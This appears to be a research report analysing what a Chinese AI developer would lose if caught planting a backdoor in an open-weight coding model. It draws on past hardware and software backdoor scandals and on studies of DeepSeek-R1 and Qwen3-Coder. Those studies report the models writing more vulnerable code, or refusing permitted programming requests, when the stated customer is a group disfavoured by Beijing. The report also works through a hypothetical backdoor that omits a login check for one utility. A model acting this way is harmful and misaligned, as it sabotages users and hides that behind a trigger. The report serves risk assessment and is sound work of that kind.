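On October 4, 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese operatives had hidden spy chips on server motherboards from the American company Supermicro, and that some of the servers had gone to Apple and Amazon. Supermicro's shares were down 60 percent at one point that day and ended it down 41 percent, at $12.60 (Vanian, 2018, *Stock in Server Company Super Micro Cratered After Report Alleging Chinese Hacking*).

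Apple and Amazon denied Bloomberg's report of malicious chips in Supermicro hardware. Supermicro (2018) said that it had never found such a chip and that no customer had reported one. Five years later, nobody had produced one and Bloomberg had not retracted the report, according to Daring Fireball (2023), a technology blog that had criticized the story from the start. Supermicro's share price had recovered by April 1, 2019, when it was $21.90, slightly above the $21.40 before the report (Reynolds, *Supermicro Nine Months Later*). It rose about fourteenfold between the start of 2023 and March 2024, as demand for AI servers grew rapidly (Fortune, 2024).

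Supermicro's shares had the biggest one-day fall among these cases, though the accusation against it was one of the weakest. Investors were already nervous because Nasdaq had suspended trading in the shares that August over late financial reports. Denials from Apple and Amazon, the alleged victims, probably did much to help the shares recover, since both companies could search their own servers. Nobody could clear an AI model as convincingly, because its users can't search the weights for a backdoor.

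Even a temporary fall in value is expensive for a company that has to raise money before it recovers. If Moonshot had to sell $3 billion of shares while its value was 41 percent below $50 billion, it would give up about 10 percent of the company instead of 6 percent. The difference would be worth about $2 billion once the price recovered.

### RSA and Juniper

RSA Security, then owned by EMC, sold a toolkit called BSAFE that other companies used to add encryption to their products. By default it used a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG. Encryption keys come from random numbers, so anyone who can predict the generator's output can work out the keys. According to Princeton CITP, a technology policy center's blog, suspicions that the US National Security Agency (NSA) could do this date from 2007, while The Register (2014) dates the first concerns to 2006. RSA did not advise customers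 to stop using the generator until September 2013, after the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden had leaked documents about the agency's work against encryption.

That December, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million to make Dual_EC the default. Menn (2014), in *Insight into the NSA's Weakening of Crypto Standards*, describes RSA as the only major company to have made it the default. The sum was more than a third of what the relevant division had earned the previous year. RSA denied knowingly installing a backdoor, in what Princeton CITP called a "vehement but artfully worded quasi-denial." The evidence for the payment is much stronger than the evidence that RSA knew what it was for.

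RSA's sales kept growing after the backdoor revelations. IT-Online reported growth of 17 percent in the last quarter of 2013, and EMC's *Form 8-K* reported 5 percent for the whole of 2014. If the revelations caused the entire slowdown, they cost RSA about a tenth of one year's revenue. The loss was probably smaller, since growth had sped up in that quarter and might have slowed anyway. RSA also sold many products unrelated to BSAFE.

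Security experts were angrier than customers. Dark Reading's *9 Security Experts Boycott RSA Conference* reported that at least nine refused to attend the RSA-branded industry conference. The conference still drew a record crowd of more than 28,500, according to SecurityWeek.

In the earlier example of a narrow payload, a company with a 0.5 percent chance of discovery needed to gain more than about $27 million for a backdoor to be worth the risk. RSA changed a default setting for only $10 million, though it may not have understood what it was agreeing to.

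Dual_EC was also involved in a scandal at Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment. In December 2015 Juniper announced that it had found unauthorized code in ScreenOS, the operating system of some of its firewalls. One change let anyone who knew a hidden password log in, and another let an outsider decrypt private traffic. ScreenOS already used Dual_EC, and whoever made the second change had replaced one of the generator's constants with their own, which in effect gave them control of an existing back door. The change was deliberate, but nobody has publicly proved who made it. Juniper issued a patch and presented itself as the victim. Its revenue rose by about 3 percent in 2016, although sales of its security products, already in decline, fell further.

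### Sony BMG, Lenovo and Pinduoduo

In 2005 the record company Sony BMG sold CDs that installed hidden software on customers' computers to stop them from copying music. One version, XCP, concealed its files with a rootkit, a tool that hides programs from the computer's owner. Viruses could hide in the same way. IEEE Spectrum reports that XCP was on 52 albums, which sold more than 2.1 million copies. According to the *FAQ on the Sony BMG settlement* by EFF, a digital rights group, the company first denied that the software was a security risk, and one of its executives asked why people should care about rootkits when most didn't know what they were. The company then recalled the discs.

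The states' complaint, as summarized by the Arizona Attorney General, alleged that Sony BMG had used software designed to hide its files. Sony BMG wanted to prevent copying, not to steal from customers. Virus Bulletin's *Sony rootkit settlement costs escalate* (2007) put the company's settlements with 42 states at $5.75 million. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Lockyer Announces Settlement with SONY BMG* reported more than 12.6 million discs with one of two kinds of copy protection, so the settlements cost about 46 cents per disc. That figure excludes the recall and a federal settlement, described in Redmond Channel Partner's *Sony BMG Settles CD Rootkit Charges* (2007), that provided up to $150 per damaged computer. Angry fans could hardly switch suppliers, since no other label sold the same albums.

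Lenovo also suffered little, although laptop buyers could choose another brand. From late 2014 it installed advertising software called Superfish on some of its consumer laptops. Superfish intercepted encrypted web pages to insert advertisements. It used the same security key on every machine, so an attacker who extracted the key could impersonate a bank's website to any of these laptops. This became public in February 2015, and in 2017 Lenovo settled with the US Federal Trade Commission and paid 32 states $3.5 million. It remained the world's largest PC maker in 2015 and 2016. Like Sony BMG, Lenovo had installed the software on purpose but had not intended to expose its customers to hackers.

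In March 2023 Google suspended the Chinese shopping app Pinduoduo from its app store after researchers found malicious code in versions distributed elsewhere. The code exploited flaws in Android phones to reach data that the owner had not agreed to share. CNN then reported, citing current and former employees, that the company had set up a team of about 100 people to find and exploit such flaws. This is the strongest public evidence of intent for any commercial company discussed here. The parent company's revenue still rose 90 percent that year, to about 248 billion yuan. Most of the app's users were in China, where Google's store doesn't operate and regulators announced no penalty, and the app's prices were very low.

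### Routers with hidden remote control

In the newest case, Jacob Baines of the security firm VulnCheck reported in August 2026 that at least 20 router models from the Chinese brand Zbtlink contained a hidden program. Vicens reported for Reuters that affected routers contacted an address in China every 35 seconds, and that whoever controlled that address or hijacked the connection could take over the device. WaterISAC's *Backdoor Identified in Chinese-Made Zbtlink Router Firmware* (2026), an alert for water utilities, relays VulnCheck's findings that the program came from the factory and that at least 100,000 affected routers were in use.

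VulnCheck sells information about security flaws and benefits from the publicity, but Zbtlink confirmed that the program existed. The company said it was meant "solely as an after-sales technical support tool," for use only when customers asked for help. Baines answered that this did not explain the program's hard-to-spot name. Tom's Hardware's *Security researchers find surveillance implants in Chinese-made routers sold worldwide* reported that the program posed as an ordinary part of the operating system. The reports therefore establish that the routers had a concealed way in, but DW's *Router's 'backdoor' to China raises cybersecurity concerns* (2026) found no public evidence that anyone had used it against customers.

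Three weeks later, *Chinese Implants in the Supply Chain* (Baines, 2026) described two more such programs in an older router from the same manufacturer. One accepted commands from anyone on the internet, and a scan found it running on 203 devices in 22 countries. The router's software dated from 2019, and Baines found no earlier public report of the program, so it had apparently gone unnoticed for about seven years in a product that anyone could buy and take apart. The code also suggests that a second Chinese company developed the software, which makes it less clear who was responsible.

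Zbtlink suspended sales of the affected models within days. It is too early to say how much the scandal hurt the company. The manufacturer's hardware is also sold under many brands other than Zbtlink. VulnCheck had bought the older router, branded Deep Orange, on Amazon from a small firm in New York. Many owners will never realize that the news is about their router, much as Cursor's customers did not know they were using Kimi. Government action was also patchy. The US communications regulator had banned new foreign-made routers in the spring, but Schenck (2026), in *Maybe the FCC was onto something*, pointed out that the ban did not cover older models such as these.

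### American vendors after Snowden

Snowden's disclosures put American technology vendors as a group under suspicion, a position similar to that of Chinese AI developers today. In August 2013 Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, forecast that American cloud companies would lose between $21.5 billion and $35 billion over three years. He relied partly on a survey in which 10 percent of respondents outside the United States said they had canceled a project with an American cloud provider. An analyst at the research firm Forrester estimated that the wider industry could lose up to $180 billion.

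Measured losses are much harder to find. In the quarter that ended in October 2013, orders to the network equipment maker Cisco fell 18 percent in China, 25 percent in Brazil and 30 percent in Russia. Cisco's managers blamed the disclosures for part of the Chinese decline, but other emerging markets were weak too. Chinese buyers could also turn to domestic suppliers such as Huawei, and their government encouraged them to switch. In 2014 the German government decided to end a network contract with Verizon.

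Amazon's cloud revenue grew from about $3.1 billion in 2013 to $7.9 billion in 2015. This growth doesn't refute Castro's forecast, because revenue might have grown faster without Snowden's revelations. But most foreign customers evidently wanted the service more than they feared the NSA, and few non-American providers could match it.

### What share prices show

Individual scandals are easy to misread because many other things affect a company's results. Event studies try to get around this by looking at many companies at once. They compare each share's movement around an announcement with its normal movement given the rest of the market that day. The difference shows how much investors expect the news to cost the company. That cost includes fines and repairs as well as lost customers, so isolating the reputational loss takes a further step.

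Rahul Telang and Sunil Wattal (2007) studied 147 announcements of software vulnerabilities and found that the vendor lost about 0.6 percent of its market value on average. Losses were larger for small vendors, vendors in competitive markets, and vendors that had no patch ready. These flaws were mostly honest mistakes, and the study did not separate lost reputation from other costs.

Losses are far larger when dishonesty is proven. In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin (2008) examined 585 companies that US regulators had pursued for misstating their finances. Exposure wiped out each dollar of inflated market value plus another $3.08. They attributed $0.36 of the extra loss to legal penalties and $2.71 to reputation. They calculated the reputational loss by subtracting everything else, so it may include the effect of other bad news that came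 out at the same time. Even if other news accounted for half of it, the reputational loss would still be several times the legal penalties.

Reputational penalties also depend on who was harmed. In a study of 478 environmental violations, Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly (2005) found that companies' losses were about as large as their legal penalties, so little or none of the loss was reputational. John Armour, Colin Mayer and Andrea Polo (2017) studied British companies that financial regulators had punished. They found reputational losses of nearly nine times the fines when the misconduct had harmed customers or investors, but none when it had harmed outsiders.

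### Why some companies paid more than others

Among the commercial companies, investors reacted most strongly to the accusation against Supermicro and least to the one against Pinduoduo, at least at first. Yet the proof of intent was weakest for Supermicro and strongest for Pinduoduo. The damage seems to depend more on what an accusation implies for the buyer. A hidden chip in a server threatens the server's owner, and the threat has no obvious limit. Software that blocks copying or inserts advertisements is obnoxious, but its purpose is clear and it stops mattering once people remove it.

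A narrow backdoor is hard to classify as harm to customers or harm to outsiders. If Qwen left out a login check in an application for one power utility, the victims would be the utility and the contractor that used Qwen to write the application. Almost every other Qwen user would still get the product they wanted. They might treat the utility's trouble as somebody else's problem, as customers of polluting companies seem to do. But they also could not tell whether they would be next, and that fear is the main reason to expect a heavier penalty than the harm to one utility would suggest.

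Customers who lose trust in a supplier can leave only if they have an alternative. A government that wanted to replace Crypto's machines had to re-equip its embassies and find a supplier that foreign spies did not control. A company that used BSAFE had to change and retest its own products. Switching was easier for customers of DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued certificates confirming websites' identities, because they could get new certificates elsewhere. Hackers broke into DigiNotar in the summer of 2011 and issued false certificates. Nobody accused the company of intending this, but once the breach became public, browser makers stopped accepting its certificates, and it was bankrupt within about three weeks.

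A few browser makers were able to withdraw trust in DigiNotar on behalf of millions of users. Switzerland's export authorities had similar power over Crypto International. Where no such gatekeeper acts, or where it controls only part of the market, as Google did with Pinduoduo, each customer has to follow the news and decide alone, which most apparently don't bother to do.

### The cases nobody discovered

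All of these companies were caught or at least accused. Vendors that hid a backdoor successfully lost nothing and appear in no study, so these cases are very weak evidence of how often planting one benefits the vendor. Crypto AG was nearly one of those undetected vendors. If nobody had leaked the CIA's and BND's histories, it would look like a company that survived some ugly rumors in the 1990s and quietly sold its business in 2018.

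This gap does not by itself bias estimates of *L*, the loss after discovery and proof, because the expected-loss formula accounts for undiscovered backdoors separately, through *d*. But the discovered cases may not be typical. Crude backdoors that affect many customers are easier to find than subtle ones and probably cause more outrage. Counting only these would overstate *L* for a narrow payload.

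Another bias works in the opposite direction, because a list of well-known cases makes survival look more common than it is. People remember the scandals at Sony, Lenovo and Juniper because these companies are famous, and famous companies usually have other products to sell. A small vendor that loses its customers after a scandal closes, and people stop discussing it. A start-up with one flagship model has less to fall back on than Lenovo did.

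### Estimating *L* for a model developer

Several features of open-weight models make a heavy penalty more likely. Customers who pay for API access can often leave within days, unlike Crypto AG's customers. Hugging Face and the large American cloud companies could stop offering the developer's models, much as browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar's certificates. The developer can publish a corrected model but cannot patch copies that people have already downloaded, and Telang and Wattal's study found that vendors' share prices fell further when no patch was available.

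Two other features reduce the penalty. Users who run the weights for free have no payments to withdraw. Judging by Pinduoduo, customers also forgive a lot when a product is cheap, and low cost is one of the main attractions of Chinese models.

The cases give some reference points for a company worth $50 billion. The last column uses the running example's other assumptions, under which the expected loss is 16.5 percent of *L*.

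| Reference point | Share of value lost | *L* | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average software vulnerability | 0.6% | $0.3 billion | $0.05 billion |
| Running example | 20% | $10 billion | $1.65 billion |
| Supermicro's first day | 41% | $20.5 billion | $3.4 billion |
| Near-total loss, as at Crypto International | 100% | $50 billion | $8.25 billion |

For a start-up that depends on one family of models and has many foreign customers, a lasting loss of 10% to 50% of its value, or $5 billion to $25 billion, seems a reasonable estimate. This range is a judgment, since no past case matches the situation closely. The low end reflects how quickly buyers forgave RSA and Lenovo, and the high end assumes that nearly all foreign business disappears. A conglomerate like Alibaba would lose a much smaller share, probably a few percent, because most of its customers buy something other than AI.

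With a 30 percent chance of discovery, a rough estimate is enough. To outweigh a gain of $0.5 billion, *L* only has to exceed about $3 billion, which is 6 percent of the start-up's value or 1 percent of a $300 billion conglomerate's. With a 1 percent chance of discovery, *L* would have to exceed $91 billion, which is more than the start-up is worth. Even a $10 million payment like RSA's would then be worth taking unless proof would cost the company at least $1.8 billion.

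## How the market took the findings of weaker code from DeepSeek and Qwen

Nobody has proved that an AI developer planted a backdoor, so there is no example of customers punishing a developer for it. But since September 2025, three companies have published evidence that models from DeepSeek or Alibaba write less secure code for certain customers. The market's reaction to these findings is the closest thing to a measurement of *L0*, the loss a company suffers when people find a suspicious behavior but cannot show that anyone intended it.

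### Different customers, different code

*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike, describes the earliest of these experiments. CrowdStrike gave DeepSeek-R1 50 programming tasks with 121 versions of the instructions, which differed only in whom they said the code was for. One version named a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan, and another named nobody. CrowdStrike sent every combination five times, for a total of 30,250 requests, and had another language model score the security of the answers.

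CrowdStrike found vulnerable code in 19 percent of DeepSeek R1's answers when the instructions named no customer or setting. For the same tasks, the figure was 27.2 percent when the instructions mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. R1 also refused 45 percent of requests on behalf of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China has banned. It would plan the program in its written reasoning and then reply that it could not help. A filter on DeepSeek's servers cannot explain the refusals, because CrowdStrike was running the published weights.

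In a follow-up, CrowdStrike asked R1 for a complete web application for a Uyghur group. R1 wrote a sign-up form and an administrator's page but no working login system, so anyone could open the page and see the users' data. The code had severe flaws every time CrowdStrike repeated the request, while a request for a football fan club's website produced milder ones. The result closely resembles the missing login check in the running example, but the trigger is far broader than one utility's name, and researchers found it by trying topics that Beijing was known to dislike.

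The Washington Post had reported the study in September 2025. Its figures seem not to match November's because the two accounts start from different baselines. The Post gave a rate of 22.8 percent for industrial control systems, rising to 42.1 percent if the Islamic State was going to run them, while November's 19 percent is for instructions that mention no setting. If both accounts draw on the same answers, mentioning an industrial control system produced nearly half of the rise from 19 to 27.2 percent, and mentioning Tibet added the other 4.4 percentage points.

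Each version of the instructions produced 250 answers (50 tasks, repeated five times), so a difference of 4.4 points is 11 answers. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in four. CrowdStrike's broader claim rests on more data. The company's list of phrases implies that Tibet appeared in 12 versions, or about 3,000 answers, enough to detect a difference of two or three points. CrowdStrike says the effects of mentioning Tibet, Uyghurs or Falun Gong were statistically significant but does not give the combined rates.

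The scoring is another possible weakness. In a human check of 85 answers, the scoring model was 91 percent accurate at identifying vulnerable code. Random errors would tend to hide a real gap, but the scoring model could create a false one if it rated code as vulnerable more often when the text mentioned Uyghurs.

### A larger gap and a stricter test

In May 2026 Booz Allen, a US government technology contractor, tested one model each from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, and one from Anthropic. Its report, *What's in America's Code?* (2026), gives the change in each model's vulnerability score when the instructions said the code was for a US government agency. The score for Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder rose by 130 percent. The scores for the DeepSeek and MiniMax models rose by 20 percent or less, and the score for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 did not change. The score for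 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 18 percent, meaning its code became more secure.

The 130 percent figure is hard to interpret. Booz Allen's technical appendix gives no significance tests or raw scores, and a score that more than doubles from a very low level may still be low. The company scored only 1,016 of its 3,389 test runs for vulnerabilities and attributes the gap to refusals. If a model refuses the requests it was most strongly trained to avoid, the remaining answers are not a representative sample.

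Booz Allen also tested instructions that named a Chinese government agency but did not publish the vulnerability scores. Without that comparison, readers cannot tell whether Qwen writes worse code for Americans or for governments in general. Booz Allen also writes in the appendix that the Chinese models refused every request to help US agencies with matters sensitive to China, but the appendix's chart shows no refusal rate above 80 percent.

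In October 2026 Hirundo, a company that modifies AI models, published a stricter test. Luria describes how the company ran a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Coder on its own and had it repeatedly build the same web service, where users could log in and store a private text. Hirundo changed only the customer, then attacked the finished apps with ready-made exploits from BaxBench, a public benchmark. An app counted as hackable only if an attack worked, so the result did not depend on a language model's rating of the code.

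Hirundo's headline figures are relative. Qwen3-Coder was 19 percent more likely to produce a hackable app for a US defense contractor than for a Chinese one. *Скрытый коммунизм в строках кода или обычная криворукость?* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian article on the study, gives the underlying rates, along with those for a version of the model that Hirundo had trained to drop its alignment with the Chinese Communist Party.

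| Comparison | Original model | Modified model |
|---|---|---|
| Hackable apps: US contractor / Chinese contractor | 70% / 59% | 56% / 55% |
| Apps that leaked private texts: Hong Kong democracy group / neutral customer | 47% / 37% | 26% / 30% |
| Hackable apps despite a request for secure code: US contractor / neutral customer | 74% / 59% | 49% / 48% |

The first comparison used 190 apps per contractor. By a standard calculation from these rates, a gap that large would arise by chance about 2 percent of the time. The other two gaps give similar results, so all three pass the usual 5 percent threshold, but not by much. The true difference between the American and Chinese contractors could plausibly be from about 1 to 21 percentage points.

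The gap may also be smaller on most other tasks. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), an article by the anoni.net community, notes that Hirundo tried 11 tasks on a small scale and picked the one with the clearest gap. Hirundo also deliberately chose the American and Hong Kong customers as extreme cases.

The gap is also small compared with the model's baseline failure rate. Uren (2026), in *Chinese AI Can Learn to Love the West*, points out that even the Chinese contractor's apps failed 59 percent of the time, so anyone planning to use this code would need other safeguards anyway. An ordinary code scanner might not be enough. Antipov reports that when Hirundo ran one on 1,840 apps, it flagged two, while BaxBench's attacks broke into 1,144. The scanner's rules were poorly suited to the main flaw, in which an app checked that a user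 had logged in but not that the requested text belonged to them.

### Sabotage or a side effect

None of the three companies claims to have shown that the flaws were intentional. CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggested that the cause was emergent misalignment, and that training the model to follow the Party's line may have led it to associate certain groups with bad things, which then affected its code. Booz Allen said it had no proof that anyone introduced the flaws intentionally, and Hirundo said it could not tell from its study whether they were deliberate.

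The September figures fit well with an unintended side effect of training. The worst reported rate was for the Islamic State, which hardly any developer, Chinese or American, would want its model to help. If R1 writes worse code for groups that its training taught it to treat negatively, the pattern could arise without anyone in Beijing choosing whom to target. One of Booz Allen's examples suggests something similar. When asked for air-defense software, MiniMax's model cited a rule against military work in its reasoning but wrote the program anyway, and the code was unusually buggy. Such a rule would also affect a request from a Chinese contractor.

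Hirundo's modified model provides further but weaker evidence that the gaps grew out of the political training. According to Antipov, the company says it used no programming tasks and none of the experiment's customers when it removed the political alignment, yet the three main gaps disappeared. But retraining can change many things at once, and the modified model also wrote somewhat safer code for the Chinese contractor and much safer code for the neutral customer who had asked for safe code. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps* reports that one significant gap remained, between the US contractor and a neutral customer. Hirundo thinks the model may now be reacting to the type of organization rather than the country.

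Sabotage is possible. An intelligence service would welcome weaker code in American defense companies, and a planted behavior disguised as political bias would be easy to explain away. But this behavior would make a poor weapon. If an American and a Chinese contractor each built 100 apps, the American contractor would get about 11 more hackable ones, and the attacker couldn't know which. Most of the Chinese contractor's apps would be hackable too.

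Helen Toner of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told the Washington Post that people had been worried about this kind of behavior largely without evidence. There is now reasonable evidence that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-Coder behave this way, but very little evidence about the motive.

The findings also need independent confirmation. Antipov writes that an outside check cast doubt on Hirundo's conclusions, but *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps* found no third-party replication by November 1. Hirundo's result partly confirms Booz Allen's, since both found that Qwen3-Coder wrote weaker code for American customers. But the studies are not fully independent. Booz Allen used the same sentence pattern and one of the same tasks as CrowdStrike, and Hirundo borrowed its neutral customer, a football fan club, from Booz Allen.

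All three companies also had something to sell. CrowdStrike's article ends with an advertisement for its security software. Booz Allen promotes its own platform for testing models and works for the government it was advising. Hirundo charges organizations to evaluate and repair open-weight models. These interests probably affect what gets published, though they don't make the measurements wrong. A security company that tested several Chinese models and found nothing would have had much less reason to write about it.

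### Silence and stronger language

DeepSeek does not appear to have responded publicly to CrowdStrike's findings, and *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps* found no response from the Qwen team to Hirundo. According to KIberblick, Alibaba also did not answer questions that same month from VentureBeat and The Register about Qwen's attempted upload to Beijing.

RSA, Supermicro and Zbtlink all responded when they came under suspicion. Alibaba stayed silent, and an outsider can't tell why. It may have seen little business at risk, in which case its managers would put *L0* close to zero. It may also have thought a denial would bring the story more attention, or its engineers may not yet have known what caused the behavior.

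The accusations grew stronger as people repeated them. CrowdStrike had called deliberate training unlikely, though it gave R1's refusals the dramatic name "intrinsic kill switch." Booz Allen said it had not seen the models insert backdoors. Luria nevertheless described both studies as "early evidence of backdoors" and compared the behavior to a sleeper agent. That description is wrong by the definition used here, which requires a backdoor to be deliberate.

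Much of the press was more careful about intent. Antipov asked in a headline whether the cause was hidden communism or ordinary clumsiness. Uren focused on whether users could remove the bias. Arghire's SecurityWeek headline described only the observed difference, as did the Washington Post's report on the original study. Readers of the coverage would have learned that some Chinese models write worse code for certain customers, but not that anyone had caught Alibaba or DeepSeek sabotaging those customers.

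In Washington, the findings mostly gave new arguments to people who already distrusted Chinese models. Booz Allen used its own results to call for a ban on these models in government and critical infrastructure. But Luria links to April 2026 coverage of the House committees' inquiry into Airbnb and Anysphere, so Congress was already investigating before Booz Allen ran its tests. Officials also had other reasons for concern, such as the data DeepSeek's app collects. It is therefore hard to say how much of the political pressure came from the code studies.

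### Usage after September 2025

Public figures do not show that CrowdStrike's findings drove many users away from DeepSeek. Almost a year after the Washington Post reported them, DeepSeek led all developers in OpenRouter traffic, and its revenue was growing fast.

Alibaba's models also remained popular. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next came out three months after Booz Allen's tests and has been downloaded millions of times. Luria, who had strong reason to stress the danger, cites an estimate that 70 percent of newly fine-tuned models start from a Chinese base model, and mentions that the legal software company Harvey built its new model on Kimi.

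These figures do not properly compare usage before and after the findings. The Chinese share of Hugging Face downloads covers about six months on either side of the Post's report, and the rise of Chinese models on OpenRouter began long before it. Monthly sales by country would be the most useful figures, but DeepSeek does not publish them.

Rapid growth can also hide a real loss. Suppose suspicion cost DeepSeek 5 percent of its revenue while that revenue was doubling every three months. New sales would replace the loss in about a week, and the quarterly figures would look normal, but the company would still be earning less than it would have without the suspicion.

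DeepSeek's new funding is also a poor measure of foreign trust, because its backers include large Chinese companies and state investors, who may expect to make money in China whatever American customers think. Some may even prefer a company that depends less on foreigners.

No company appears to have said publicly that it dropped DeepSeek or Qwen because of the three studies. A firm could have dropped the models quietly, and many engineers may have stopped using Qwen3-Coder for sensitive work without telling anyone. Still, competitors would have been happy to publicize a well-known customer's departure.

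The best-known American users also had little reason to leave. Airbnb uses Qwen for customer service, so it is hardly affected if another Qwen model writes bad code for defense contractors. Anysphere built its coding tool on Kimi, and Booz Allen found no change in security when it tested the same generation of Kimi.

Users of the affected models could often switch to a newer one from the same developer. DeepSeek, for example, already had newer models when CrowdStrike published its full account, ten months after R1's release. A customer worried about R1 could upgrade, but only new tests would show whether the problem was gone.

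US government agencies and their contractors had the most reason to worry, but many of them already could not use these models and so had no business to withdraw. Booz Allen notes that the Department of War and some other agencies had already banned Chinese AI models on government systems, for contractors as well as employees.

### What unproven suspicion seems to cost

In the running example, *L0* is $1 billion, or 2 percent of the value of a $50 billion start-up. The reaction to the three studies gives only a rough check on that number. Nobody has reported a measurable loss, so the evidence is consistent with a loss of zero, but it is hard to tell how large a loss could have gone unnoticed.

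Suppose the start-up has annualized revenue of $1 billion, half of it from abroad, and investors value it at 50 times revenue, about what Moonshot's investors were paying in September. If suspicion permanently drives away 1 percent of foreign revenue, the company loses $5 million a year in revenue and $250 million in value. Losing 5 percent would lower its value by $1.25 billion. Either loss would be hard to notice in a company growing as fast as Moonshot or DeepSeek.

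For suspicion this weak, a reasonable range for *L0* is zero to about $1.25 billion, with the lower half more likely. Most customers outside the affected groups had no reason to leave, and some who left will come back or be replaced. The upper end assumes investors treat every lost dollar as permanent.

With a 30 percent chance of discovery and a $10 billion loss if investigators prove intent, the range gives these expected losses:

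| *L0* | Intent proved half the time | Intent proved one time in ten |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1.50 billion | $0.30 billion |
| $0.25 billion | $1.54 billion | $0.37 billion |
| $1 billion | $1.65 billion | $0.57 billion |
| $1.25 billion | $1.69 billion | $0.64 billion |

The exact value of *L0* hardly matters if investigators can usually prove what happened, but it can decide the outcome if they succeed only one time in ten. To outweigh a gain of $0.5 billion, *L0* would then have to exceed about $0.74 billion, equivalent to a permanent loss of roughly 3 percent of foreign revenue. The public record cannot show whether the findings from CrowdStrike, Booz Allen and Hirundo cost anyone that much, but it gives no reason to assume that they did.

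For a conglomerate, a loss of this size is even harder to detect. One billion dollars is a third of a percent of a $300 billion company, and ordinary trading often moves a share price by more than that in a day. An unproven accusation can still cause a much larger fall. ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Accused of AI Model Theft by Anthropic, Shares Drop* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Hong Kong shares fell 4.8 percent in June after Anthropic accused it of using thousands of proxy accounts to copy Claude's abilities. The same percentage fall would reduce the hypothetical conglomerate's value by about $14 billion.

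This fall is a poor estimate of *L0* for suspicious code because it is one day's movement, not adjusted for the rest of the market. The accusation also came while the Senate was considering a blacklist for companies that copied American models, shortly after the Defense Department had put Alibaba on a list of its own, so investors were probably worried about what the US government might do. But the episode suggests that suspicion lowers a company's market value when sanctions are likely to follow, whether or not any customer leaves.

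These estimates all apply when suspicion is weak. If a model omitted a login check only from code it wrote for one American utility, the omission would look much more deliberate, and *L0* could then be several billion dollars.

### Why growth says little about a proven backdoor

The evidence does not show that customers are indifferent to sabotage or that they would forgive a proven backdoor, because people can react very differently to a small chance of sabotage than to a certainty.

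Suppose a software firm would lose $10 million if its coding model sabotaged a product, and replacing the model would cost $1 million. The firm should switch once it puts the chance of sabotage above 10 percent. If the three studies raise its estimate from 1 percent to 5 percent, it keeps the model and the developer loses no revenue. Proof of sabotage would raise the estimate to nearly 100 percent, and the firm would switch. If most customers are in a similar position, a developer could keep most of them through several unproven accusations but lose nearly all of them after a proven one.

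A proven backdoor would also do a different kind of harm. Customers can deal with Qwen3-Coder's weak code by testing it properly, which they ought to do anyway when more than half of the apps fail. Testing could not reassure them in the same way after a backdoor, and even customers who had never heard of BaxBench would understand that somebody had tried to harm them.

Proof of a backdoor would put pressure on Hugging Face and the cloud companies that offer DeepSeek and Qwen models. They can defend offering the models as long as the worst finding is a disputed gap in code quality.

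The growth is still some evidence of what customers will tolerate. People who kept using DeepSeek after reading about CrowdStrike's study were willing to accept some risk for a cheap and capable model, and a few would probably stay even after proof of a backdoor, much as Pinduoduo's shoppers did. For a developer with many foreign business customers, this is a reason to favor the lower part of the $5 billion to $25 billion range for *L*, but it hardly justifies going below it.

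## When the state orders the company to cooperate

A company that considers planting a backdoor for its own profit can drop the idea without consequence. If the Chinese government orders Moonshot or Alibaba to plant one, the company also faces consequences for refusing, and the officials who give the order do not bear the loss of customers. The company then has to weigh its fear of losing customers against its fear of the state.

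### What Chinese law requires

China's National Intelligence Law took effect in June 2017, and legislators amended it the following year. The dispute about Chinese technology companies centers on three of its articles:

- Article 7 requires all organizations and citizens to "support, assist and cooperate with" intelligence work "in accordance with the law," and to protect any intelligence secrets they learn. It also promises state protection to those who help.
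- Article 8 requires intelligence agencies to follow the law, respect human rights, and safeguard the legitimate rights and interests of individuals and organizations.
- Article 14 allows the agencies to demand "necessary support, assistance or cooperation" from organizations and citizens, in the translation by China Justice Observer, a legal information site.

The National People's Congress's *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) sets milder penalties than its reputation suggests. Anyone who obstructs intelligence work faces disciplinary action, a warning or up to 15 days in detention, with criminal prosecution in serious cases. Leaking secrets about intelligence work carries similar penalties. The law also provides rewards for significant contributions, compensation for property lost through helping, and a right for companies to report agents who exceed their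 powers.

Other laws impose overlapping duties. The 2015 National Security Law requires organizations to assist security, police and military bodies and to keep any state secrets they learn confidential, according to China Justice Observer. The *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (China Daily, 2023) requires telecom and internet companies to help state security officers, but only when the officers are investigating espionage. Lawmakers have also widened what counts as secret. *Kinas underrättelselag* (Carlsson, 2025), a Swedish brief on the intelligence law, describes a newer category of "work secrets," which fall short of state secrets but could cause harm if leaked.

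An order to plant a backdoor would almost certainly be secret, so the company could not warn its customers. If someone later found the backdoor, the company could not defend itself by saying it had no choice.

### Whether the duty covers a backdoor

None of these laws mentions backdoors, and Huawei, the Chinese telecom equipment maker, based its legal defense on that omission. In May 2018 it gave the US communications regulator a legal opinion it had commissioned from Zhong Lun, a Chinese law firm. Zhong Lun argued that no law empowers the authorities to demand backdoors, that the law protects companies' legitimate interests, and that the intelligence law does not bind Huawei's subsidiaries and employees abroad.

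In the Financial Times article *Is Huawei compelled by Chinese law to help with espionage?*, Yang (2019) put these claims to other lawyers. Lester Ross, a partner at the American firm WilmerHale in Beijing, called the first "disingenuous" because it avoided the larger question of what cooperation an agency can demand. Zhong Lun replied that the law does not compel "malicious activities."

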